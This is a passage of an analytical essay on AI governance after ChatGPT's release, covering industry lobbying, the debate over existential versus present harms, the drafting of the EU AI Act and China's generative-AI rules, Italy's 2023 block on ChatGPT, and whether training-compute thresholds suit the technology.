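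These companies affect which problems governments notice by hiring leading researchers, funding academic work and controlling the platforms and advertising that news organisations depend on. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, a summary of the 2024 article, mentions Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out after she raised concerns about large language models. The companies also affect which solutions governments consider, because they own the digital infrastructure, which makes policies that use their products look cheap and practical. In politics, they fund candidates, pay lobbyists and hire former officials.

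The testing institutes are a good example of governments' dependence on developers, because they needed the consent of the companies, which supplied part of the solution to a problem they had created. Most critics still like this part of the 2023 response.

A second article by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, calls the companies "super" policy entrepreneurs because their role extends much further than that of Kingdon's ordinary advocates. According to NUS's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, Taeihagh had expected more conflict between governments and technology firms but found that generative AI had moved them towards "symbiosis". He also says that public backlash can still stop the companies from getting their way.

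A theory like this is hard to disprove because it can treat both OpenAI's request for a licensing agency in 2023 and its request for a hands-off approach in 2025 as evidence of influence. The companies also disagreed with one another, as IBM and OpenAI did over licensing. In October 2023 the US government restricted Nvidia's chip sales to China, a costly binding rule on one of the most powerful firms in the industry. The theory is much better at explaining why companies were always part of the policy discussions than at predicting which of them would get the policies they wanted.

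### The growth in lobbying

Tanglis and O'Grady compiled Public Citizen's figures by searching federal disclosure forms for lobbyists who mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres at least once in a year. Nine in ten of the lobbyists they counted in 2025 mentioned AI itself.

| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
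| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

Many of these people worked for several clients. If each lobbyist is counted once per client, the total rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, and companies or their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 figure. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 such lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, a sum that is not limited to AI. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* that by April 2026 Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun political spending to influence AI rules.

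Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the lobbyists "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their data show how many people lobbied, but not what those people asked for or whether they got it. A hospital association that mentions AI once counts as much as a firm fighting a safety bill. Their conclusion has some support. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* found lawmakers and lobbyists who credited the industry's campaign with the lack of legislation, though lobbyists have a reason to tell clients that their work succeeded.

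Lobbying was flat until ChatGPT appeared and then grew for three years, so most of the new lobbyists arrived after the White House had chosen voluntary promises and a reporting requirement. Their arrival better explains why Congress passed so little in 2024 and 2025 than why the first measures were light.

### Whether talk of extinction crowded out present harms

Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies how AI affects society, also criticised the debate in 2023. She said of the pause letter that focusing on hypothetical, long-term risks distracted from the regulation people needed immediately (*Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*). She was more worried that Google and Microsoft would dominate the market, that creative workers would lose their jobs and that companies were exaggerating what their products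 could do.

In *AI's False Gods* (2025), the institute argues that fears of extinction helped to "prop up and speed along" the industry. This extends the earlier complaint that such warnings advertise the product's power. At the Senate hearings, for example, Stuart Russell, who had signed the extinction statement, said that human-level AI might be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is about 222 times the value of the American stock market.

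AI Now also thinks the Senate's slow process suited the companies. When Schumer's group published its roadmap, the institute's directors, Kak and Myers West, called the nine forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into closed meetings. AI Now and other groups responded with a "shadow report", in which they warned that a process with "industry in the driver's seat" would fail the public, according to Axios' *Shadow AI report released* (2024). Eight months did pass between the first forum and the roadmap, which was not a bill. But the delay could equally have come from senators disagreeing about what to pass.

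Hoes and Gilardi tested whether fear of AI's existential risks displaces concern about its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read apocalyptic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems. This is good evidence about the public, but it does not show how officials divide their time.

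*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms*, an essay from late 2023, looked at policy, web searches and funding. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, called each piece of evidence weak by itself. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. When searches about extinction rose, interest in copyright was slightly lower and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, was slightly higher. Interest in most other topics barely differed. The Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million in August 2023, its largest grant to the group up to then. The Bletchley summit was a partial exception, because three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

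Congress's record does not fit the displacement argument either. The one relevant law it had passed by the end of 2025, on intimate images, dealt with a present harm. People worried about biased software and people worried about extinction both failed to get the broad law they wanted, which suggests that they faced a common obstacle and were not each other's main problem. Some of AI Now's allies acted on roughly that view in March 2024, when the American Civil Liberties Union and others joined AI Now in writing to Commerce Secretary Raimondo about the new testing institute. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) reports that they wanted the institute to start with the harms AI was already causing, and that they did not ask her to close it.

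### Rules for models that did not exist

Leicht accepts that the dangers of advanced AI are real but thinks pushing for binding rules in 2023 and 2024 was a mistake. He saw no obvious sign that two years of campaigning had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely.

The push for strict rules also damaged its advocates' credibility. To win support, they had to describe future disasters vividly, and busy officials remembered the disasters better than the caveats. Some came away believing that AI would soon help terrorists make pathogens. When later evidence suggested that the models of the time gave only limited help, the officials trusted the advocates less. Leicht compares this to the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf does eventually come.

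Rules for future models are also hard to defend politically, because companies face the paperwork immediately, while the benefit is preventing a disaster years later, which doesn't noticeably improve any voter's life. In Europe, safety advocates who wanted duties for general-purpose models had to defend the whole AI Act, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, many opponents of SB 1047 kept fighting it after its supporters made substantial concessions, and Leicht expects them to organise faster next time.

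He thinks governments should have put the effort into the testing institutes, giving them more money and a firmer legal basis. The institutes attracted little opposition when governments founded them, they built up expertise, and their advice would carry weight once the dangers were easier to see.

Leicht's claim about opponents is the least certain part of this view. AI lobbying grew by two-thirds in 2023, before California's legislators introduced SB 1047, and much of it came from hospitals, banks, film companies and arms manufacturers. Many of those firms would have hired lobbyists whatever safety advocates did. Leicht also presents institutions as an alternative to alarm, but Britain founded its institute during that alarm, at a summit about catastrophic risk. If campaigners had not warned of extinction, Sunak might have had less reason to fund it.

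Leicht concedes that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller incidents first. He writes that if 2023 was the only chance, advocates should, if anything, have pushed harder.

### If no better window comes

In a later essay, *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht gives several reasons to doubt that a better chance will come. Safeguards may stop amateurs from misusing AI, so the first serious harm could be a catastrophe caused by a skilled and determined group. Near misses rarely make the news. Job losses may come too gradually to force politicians to respond at any point.

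Governments may also misread a shock. If hackers used AI to plan an attack on a power grid, it would look at first like any other cyberattack, and legislators would tighten the rules for power companies. After a pandemic, investigators might need years to find that AI had helped to design the virus. Leicht therefore wants more experts who can quickly trace a harm to AI. Such experts would also deal with the confusion in Elmore's imagined hospitals.

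Even a shock that everyone connects with AI can help the wrong cause. Leicht's example is DeepSeek's R1, which he considers a fairly marginal technical event that the media and markets magnified. People with bad ideas also prepare for shocks, so preparation does not solve this problem. For example, a group of American foreign-policy thinkers had called for removing Saddam Hussein since the late 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq and removed him, although Iraq had not been involved in the attacks.

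These doubts are in tension with Leicht's earlier advice. In 2024 he thought advocates should have saved their effort for a later window, but in the newer essay he warns that people trying to shape the effects of AI "might not get a better policy window than today". He had also described alliances with unions and civil-society groups as a political burden. He now recommends them because those groups will be central to the debate if jobs or deepfakes cause the next alarm. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to alliances that advocates make in a hurry to save a bill. Elmore would agree with much of the later essay.

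They still disagree about whether to campaign for strict rules now, and the answer depends heavily on how likely another useful window is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a campaign for a strict law has a 5% chance of success today. In a later window, it would have a 40% chance if advocates had spent the time building institutions and trust, but 25% if they had already campaigned and lost credibility.

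| Chance of a useful later window | Campaign now, and again later if it fails | Build first, then campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% + (95% × 80% × 25%) = 24% | 80% × 40% = 32% |
| 20% | 5% + (95% × 20% × 25%) = about 10% | 20% × 40% = 8% |

With these numbers, building first is better if the chance of a useful later window is above about 31%. If early campaigning loses no credibility, campaigning now is always better. Leicht's pathogen example suggests some loss, but he does not measure it. Elmore's advice might reduce the loss, since she wants campaigners to teach people a general view of the danger and warns that audiences mistake specific scenarios for predictions.

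The window also has to open before the harm it is meant to prevent and draw attention to the right problem. R1 drew attention to competition with China, so for safety advocates it was hardly such a window. The White House's alarm in 2026 over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos is better evidence for Leicht, because officials were reacting to a danger they could see and the testing institutes still existed to advise them.

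## Whether surprise caused the policies or sped up existing ones

Governments were already working on AI policy when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The European Union had been negotiating an AI law for nineteen months, Chinese regulators had just finished rules on synthetic media, and members of the US Congress were introducing dozens of AI bills a year. Most critics assume the surprise caused the policies, whether they think governments overreacted to ChatGPT or wasted the opportunity, but the dates only partly support this. The surprise's effect is the difference between what governments had already planned and what they later adopted.

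### A new chapter in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It required little more of chatbot makers than ensuring that people knew they were talking to a machine. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes how the EU tries to make such laws "future-proof" by regulating the uses and effects of technology rather than particular kinds. That approach works badly for general-purpose models, as Senator Hirono pointed out when IBM recommended it.

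National governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, which later wrote the pause letter, had been asking since 2021 for the act to cover general-purpose AI. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of the EU, circulated a draft that covered it. National officials settled the Council's version in November, and ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release. That version's definition of general-purpose AI included systems that answer questions or generate audio and video. Eric Goldman's complaint that the 2022 act was written without generative AI in mind therefore fits the Commission's proposal better than the Council's text.

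| Version | Date | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | None specific to it |
| Council position | December 2022 | High-risk requirements for systems with possible high-risk uses, with the details left to a later act; an exemption for providers that rule out such uses |
| Parliament position | June 2023 | Duties for all foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks, check training data and register; a summary of copyrighted training material for generative ones |
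| Political agreement | December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models; testing, security and incident reporting for those with "systemic risk" |

ChatGPT's influence is easiest to see in the European Parliament, which had not yet settled its position. Early in 2023, some negotiators suggested treating any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk, which would have covered ChatGPT. Others objected that software that only writes text is not risky at all. By June, the Parliament had dropped the idea in favour of duties for every *foundation model*, a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

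In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on general-purpose AI models and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Eighteen months earlier, France had itself circulated rules for general-purpose AI. Since then, French researchers had founded Mistral, which their government hoped could compete with OpenAI, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. The excitement over ChatGPT therefore produced pressure against regulation as well as for it. The December compromise kept binding duties but put the heaviest ones on a few models, chiefly those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

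ChatGPT did not prompt the AI Act, and there is little sign that it sped up the Act's passage, since arguments over general-purpose models took up much of 2023. Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably have passed a similar law at about the same time, with some rules for general-purpose AI. The surprise changed the purpose of those rules, because the Council had treated a general-purpose model as a component of somebody else's risky product, whereas the final Act treats the most powerful models as dangerous in themselves. The final Act is not stricter in every respect, since the Council's version could have applied high-risk requirements to many more models. If Roberta Romano's warning about laws written in a crisis applies to the AI Act, it applies mainly to the chapter on general-purpose models.

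### China had most of the parts ready

Chinese regulators had a similar head start. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, had created a government register of algorithms. In January 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on "deep synthesis", which covered software that generates text, images, sound or video. It completed the rules that November, and they took effect in January 2023. They required providers to verify users' identities and label some synthetic content.

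The regulator published separate draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. ChatGPT was not available in China, but the search company Baidu had shown its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, less than a month earlier. The regulator published the final version in July, after a month of public comment.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to make it more so |
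| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public in China cannot use the service |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set none | Warnings and suspension of service where other laws set no penalty |

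The draft's requirements for training data were nearly impossible to meet, since nobody can guarantee that billions of pages of text are true. Six other government bodies joined the regulator in issuing the final measures, including the state planning commission and the science and industry ministries, which had reasons to want a strong Chinese AI industry. Their involvement may explain why the final text gives development as much weight as security. The final measures kept the draft's political requirements that generated content uphold "core socialist values" and not call for overthrowing the state.

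ChatGPT and its Chinese imitators very probably explain why the draft appeared in April 2023, but they explain much less of its content. The registration system, security assessments and content controls already existed, which is why the regulator could write a draft in under five months. The final version was softer, which shows that a fast first draft need not be the final policy.

### Britain's turn to safety

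The British government published a white paper on AI on 29 March 2023, the same day newspapers reported the pause letter. It proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, to AI in their fields. Ministers had set out much the same approach in July 2022, so neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had yet changed it.

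Government policy changed over the next ten weeks. In March ministers had announced a taskforce on foundation models, largely to build up British capability. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, he announced the Bletchley summit. By the autumn the taskforce, soon to become the AI Safety Institute, was mainly studying the dangers of advanced models.

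Surprise explains more of the policy in Britain than in Brussels or Beijing, because the British government's 2022 plans included nothing like an international summit or a public body to test frontier models. The government had written in its 2021 national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence seriously, but it had proposed no programme of this kind in response. The order of events suggests that warnings from scientists and executives influenced Sunak more than the products did. However, he might not have listened to those warnings without ChatGPT, so the two causes are hard to separate.

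The government kept the white paper's approach alongside the new work on safety. In February 2024 it confirmed that existing regulators would apply the five principles, still without a general AI law.

### The American agenda before ChatGPT

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. He used Kingdon's theory to sort the problems, solutions and events that officials wrote about. Most of the events and statistics they cited concerned economic benefits or competition with other countries. Their proposals were mostly about research funding, military needs, access to data and skilled workers.

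The officials often mentioned ethics but seldom turned it into specific policy. When they did, as with privacy and trust, they tended to justify the policy as a way to get consumers to adopt AI. They paid less attention to inequality and human rights. Schiff suggests that officials found it easier to act on problems that seemed to have a technical fix.

Much of Executive Order 14110 continued this agenda, including the hiring drive, the easier visas and the computing time for researchers. The reporting requirement for frontier models was a clearer break. But Schiff's documents stop almost two years before ChatGPT, and the agenda changed in that time. In October 2022 the White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which dealt with biased and unsafe systems, and the Commerce Department imposed the chip controls that it tightened a year later. The National Institute of Standards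 and Technology was finishing a guide to AI risks that Congress had ordered in 2021. Agencies could therefore meet many of the order's short deadlines by extending work already under way.

Congress was already considering AI legislation before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of legislation that dealt with or mentioned AI in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, about 87 a year. Mentions of AI in legislation and congressional reports had more than tripled since the previous Congress. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reported 88 AI-related federal bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. These figures suggest that AI legislation held steady for several years, then doubled in ChatGPT's first full year. Worldwide, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according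 to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025).

Such counts are hard to compare because researchers disagree on what an AI bill is. Hatz and colleagues report 191 state bills in 2023, over five times the 2022 number, while *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) puts the 2023 figure at "more than 40". *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) cites a US Chamber of Commerce finding that every state had AI legislation enacted or pending in 2021, but also says that legislators introduced AI bills in only seventeen states in 2022. The increase in 2023 is large enough that some inconsistency in counting would not erase it. It shows that legislators were paying more attention to AI, which a surprise can cause much more easily than it can cause a law to pass.

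### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case on its own initiative after press reports about the bug. On 31 March the Garante announced that OpenAI must stop processing the data of people in Italy.

The Garante's objections went well beyond the bug. La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023) reported that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and, more seriously, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The regulator also complained that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI itself then cut off access for users in Italy and promised to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual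 Observatory.

In April the regulator offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of demands by the end of the month. The regulator summarised the demands in *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data for training. It gave people across Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form to object to that use. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or were over 13 and had a parent's consent. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements that ChatGPT made about people, but it let those people request deletion. The service returned on 28 April.

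The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million for breaking data protection law, ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* in December 2024. The Court of Rome suspended the fine three months later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The ruling did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court found that the Italian authority had no right to judge the company, and its decision removed the only such fine in Europe over the launch of a generative AI service.

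Italy's block on ChatGPT is the clearest case of a reactive measure in 2023. It followed news of a bug that had exposed users' data. OpenAI had already fixed the bug by then, and the regulator's complaint about training data had been equally valid on the day ChatGPT launched. But the rule itself predated the surprise. The EU's data protection law had applied since 2018, and the regulator had used it against another chatbot, Replika, in February.

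#### What the block cost

Two economists at Monash University used Italy's block on ChatGPT as a natural experiment. They compared how programmers' work changed in Italy with how it changed over the same days in nearby countries where ChatGPT was still available. Their data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 users and reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. The 50% figure refers only to releases of finished software by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of releasing something on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4%. Broader measures of their work did not change significantly, and neither did the work of programmers who listed no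 organisation.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Using data on more than 36,000 people, they found no significant overall effect on output, although Italians resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the two working days after the block, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The economists think ChatGPT may have been giving beginners code with errors they could not spot, but say it may simply have distracted them.

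Many Italians also bypassed the block. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that on 3 April, the first working day of the block, it raised Google searches about virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 9% over the week.

The study covers only a few days before Easter and only work on public projects, and programmers could still use other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot. It cannot show how four weeks without ChatGPT affected teachers or small businesses. But it does not support the idea that the block did serious economic damage. The block probably also protected little data while it lasted, because people could evade it so easily. The lasting benefit came from the changes OpenAI made to get the block lifted, some of which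 reached people across Europe. The Italian regulator's timing was reactive, but this evidence does not clearly show that it overreacted.

### Whether opinions changed

The drafts show what governments changed but not why. Two studies compared opinions before and after ChatGPT's release, one in newspapers and one among elected officials.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three researchers divided up the 74 and judged whether each argued mainly about short-term risks such as biased software, long-term risks such as human extinction, or neither. The number of articles grew markedly from January 2023. Most of the growth was in articles about short-term risks, with a smaller rise in those about long-term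 risks.

Academics wrote 31 of the articles and politicians 14, and no politician argued mainly about long-term risk. This suggests that a surprise can prompt many opinion articles while politicians stay fairly quiet, perhaps because Sweden expected its AI law to come from the EU. But the evidence is thin because the sample is small, the published breakdown of risks by type of author does not quite add up, and there is no comparison with another technology to show whether AI was unusual. The timing makes ChatGPT a likely reason for the extra articles, but the study did not measure whether they influenced policymakers.

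The American survey is better evidence on that point. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials from counties, towns and townships across the country in the spring of 2022, and 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, although the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant.

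The officials' support for particular policies did not change significantly. Researchers asked about fifteen, including stricter privacy rules, audits of hiring software and a universal basic income. The specific effects officials expected AI to have by 2050, such as job losses or more surveillance, did not change significantly either. Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect this, but the small number of answers could also explain the result for policies. Each official saw only five of the fifteen, which left roughly 170 answers per policy in each year, too few to detect a modest change reliably.

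The survey also cannot show that ChatGPT was the cause. The two groups contained different people, and the second group answered in May and June 2023, after GPT-4 and the pause letter and around the time of Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement. Local officials do not write federal law, and more than half of those surveyed thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings, a study would have had to survey the same officials shortly before ChatGPT's release and again in early 2023, before GPT-4 came out.

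## Whether rules based on training compute fitted the technology

President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both used training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), to identify the most powerful models. The American threshold was 10^26 FLOP and the European one is 10^25, a tenth as high. Officials settled on both in the last three months of 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model whose training compute was below both thresholds.

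### Why policymakers counted operations

A regulator worried about dangerous models would like to know what each one can do. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn this only after a developer has trained or even released the model. Developers know how much compute a model will use much earlier, because they have to reserve the chips. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office after it crosses the compute threshold or learns that it will.

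*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave the fullest defence of basing rules on training compute. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and more capable models can do more harm. Operations are easy to count, and a cloud company can check the total without seeing how the model works. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rules will normally get a weaker model. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

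Heim and Koessler called training compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They wanted governments to use it only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely.

### The arithmetic

For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers the model learns, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

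| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Above a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10^25 | EU only |
| A hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1 × 10^26 | Both |

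DeepSeek-V3 took so little compute to train mainly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. R1 is V3 with further training, and that further training would have needed about twice as much compute as V3 itself to lift R1 over the EU threshold. At the time, most developers used only a small fraction of their compute for that stage.

A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip can do 10^15 operations a second, that the run achieves 40% of that speed, and that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. Each chip would do about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. Reaching the EU threshold, which is a tenth as high, would cost about $14 million.

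These figures are roughly in line with estimates for real models. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, or $100 million per 10^26 operations. Neither sum includes salaries or experiments before the final run.

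A fixed threshold exempts fewer small firms as computing gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the $140 million would fall to about $63 million in two years.

### Dean Ball's objection

In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released the first o1 models, Dean Ball's essay *An Extraordinary Alien*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that the models had undermined the whole approach of basing rules on training compute.

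Thresholds are based on the assumption that developers make models more capable mainly by making them bigger, so that compute is a fair guide to ability. OpenAI had instead improved o1 by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to teach it to reason before answering. The model also did better the longer it worked on a problem. A training threshold does not count that extra work because it happens after training, when somebody uses the model.

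Ball said he would be surprised if either released version, o1-preview or o1-mini, had crossed the American threshold, the European threshold or the one in California's bill SB 1047. He was most impressed by o1-mini, which he thought might be almost small enough to run on a home computer. It beat much larger models on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. A later model of that size might have dangerous programming skills and still fall below every proposed threshold.

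Governments could also try to count computation during use. Ball thought this would mean monitoring everything people did with language models, which would invade their privacy and drive them towards systems that no government could see. He concluded that compute thresholds were "probably going to fail" and that regulating models in advance might not work at all, and he preferred to regulate what people did with AI. He also expected a Chinese company to produce a similar model within a few months, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

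Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that same month, partly for a reason close to Ball's. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

#### How well the objection has held up

Ball was probably wrong that o1-preview was below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists o1 as probably above it, because OpenAI likely built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI described o1-preview as an early version of o1, so it was probably above the threshold too. Epoch AI calls its judgement on o1 speculative, and agrees with Ball that o1-mini was probably below the threshold.

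R1 is much stronger evidence for his argument because DeepSeek published the figures needed to calculate its compute. GPT-5 also supports it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including programming. Epoch estimates that the new reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

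Critics had raised similar problems before o1 came out. In July 2024, the AI company Cohere, which had a commercial interest in the issue, published *The Limits of Thresholds*, which disputed that more compute necessarily meant more risk. The researcher Sara Hooker had called fixed thresholds "shortsighted", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler replied that her criticism lacked nuance, partly because it misdescribed how existing rules used thresholds.

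A May 2024 paper recommended counting only the computation used in pre-training, because the later stages usually added about 1% to the total and were hard to measure. That advice was reasonable at the time but became outdated. By September 2025, Epoch AI was reporting that developers had scaled up the later stages so fast that these stages would soon make up a large part of the total. The EU's legislators had been more cautious. An explanatory passage in the AI Act counts all the computation a developer uses to improve a model before release, including to generate artificial training data.

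Training compute is still relevant. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the compute behind leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the 2025 pause in ever-larger pre-training runs partly to a chip shortage and partly to reasoning methods that were, for a time, a cheaper way to improve models. Developers can still apply a better method to a bigger model, as Ball himself expected. Compute therefore remains a fair guide when comparing models that developers built in similar ways at about the same time, but a legal threshold also has to work across different methods and years, where compute is a poor guide.

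### How many models have crossed

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. During 2024, developers announced about two more a month. Epoch AI's published list ends in mid-2025, by which time it had found 33 such models, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

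Far fewer models have crossed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, as the first known to do so. Grok-3 came out in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have followed in May, though that estimate is speculative. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and in 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run.

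Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute figures, so Epoch AI often has to estimate them from test scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It lists GPT-4.5 at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold, but a reader's comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* implies a figure five to ten times higher, which would be well above it. A compulsory report would have settled the question, but the United States no longer required one by then.

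President Trump revoked the reporting duty on 20 January 2025, before any model known to be above 10^26 operations reached the public. The duty could still be useful before a release, because companies also had to report training they were planning or carrying out, and xAI was presumably doing one or the other with Grok-3. The threshold was quite well suited to giving the government early notice of the largest American training runs at very little cost. It could not have given notice of R1, because even a much lower threshold would not have obliged a Chinese company to report to Washington.

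The EU has had the opposite difficulty, because its threshold covers more and more models. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the code of practice for complying with the AI Act assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the strictest duties. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers, so the assumption still held in mid-2025, but it may not hold for long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's central projection was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

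### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds can answer much of this by pointing out that a filter can be useful even if it sometimes flags harmless models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts that compute is a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

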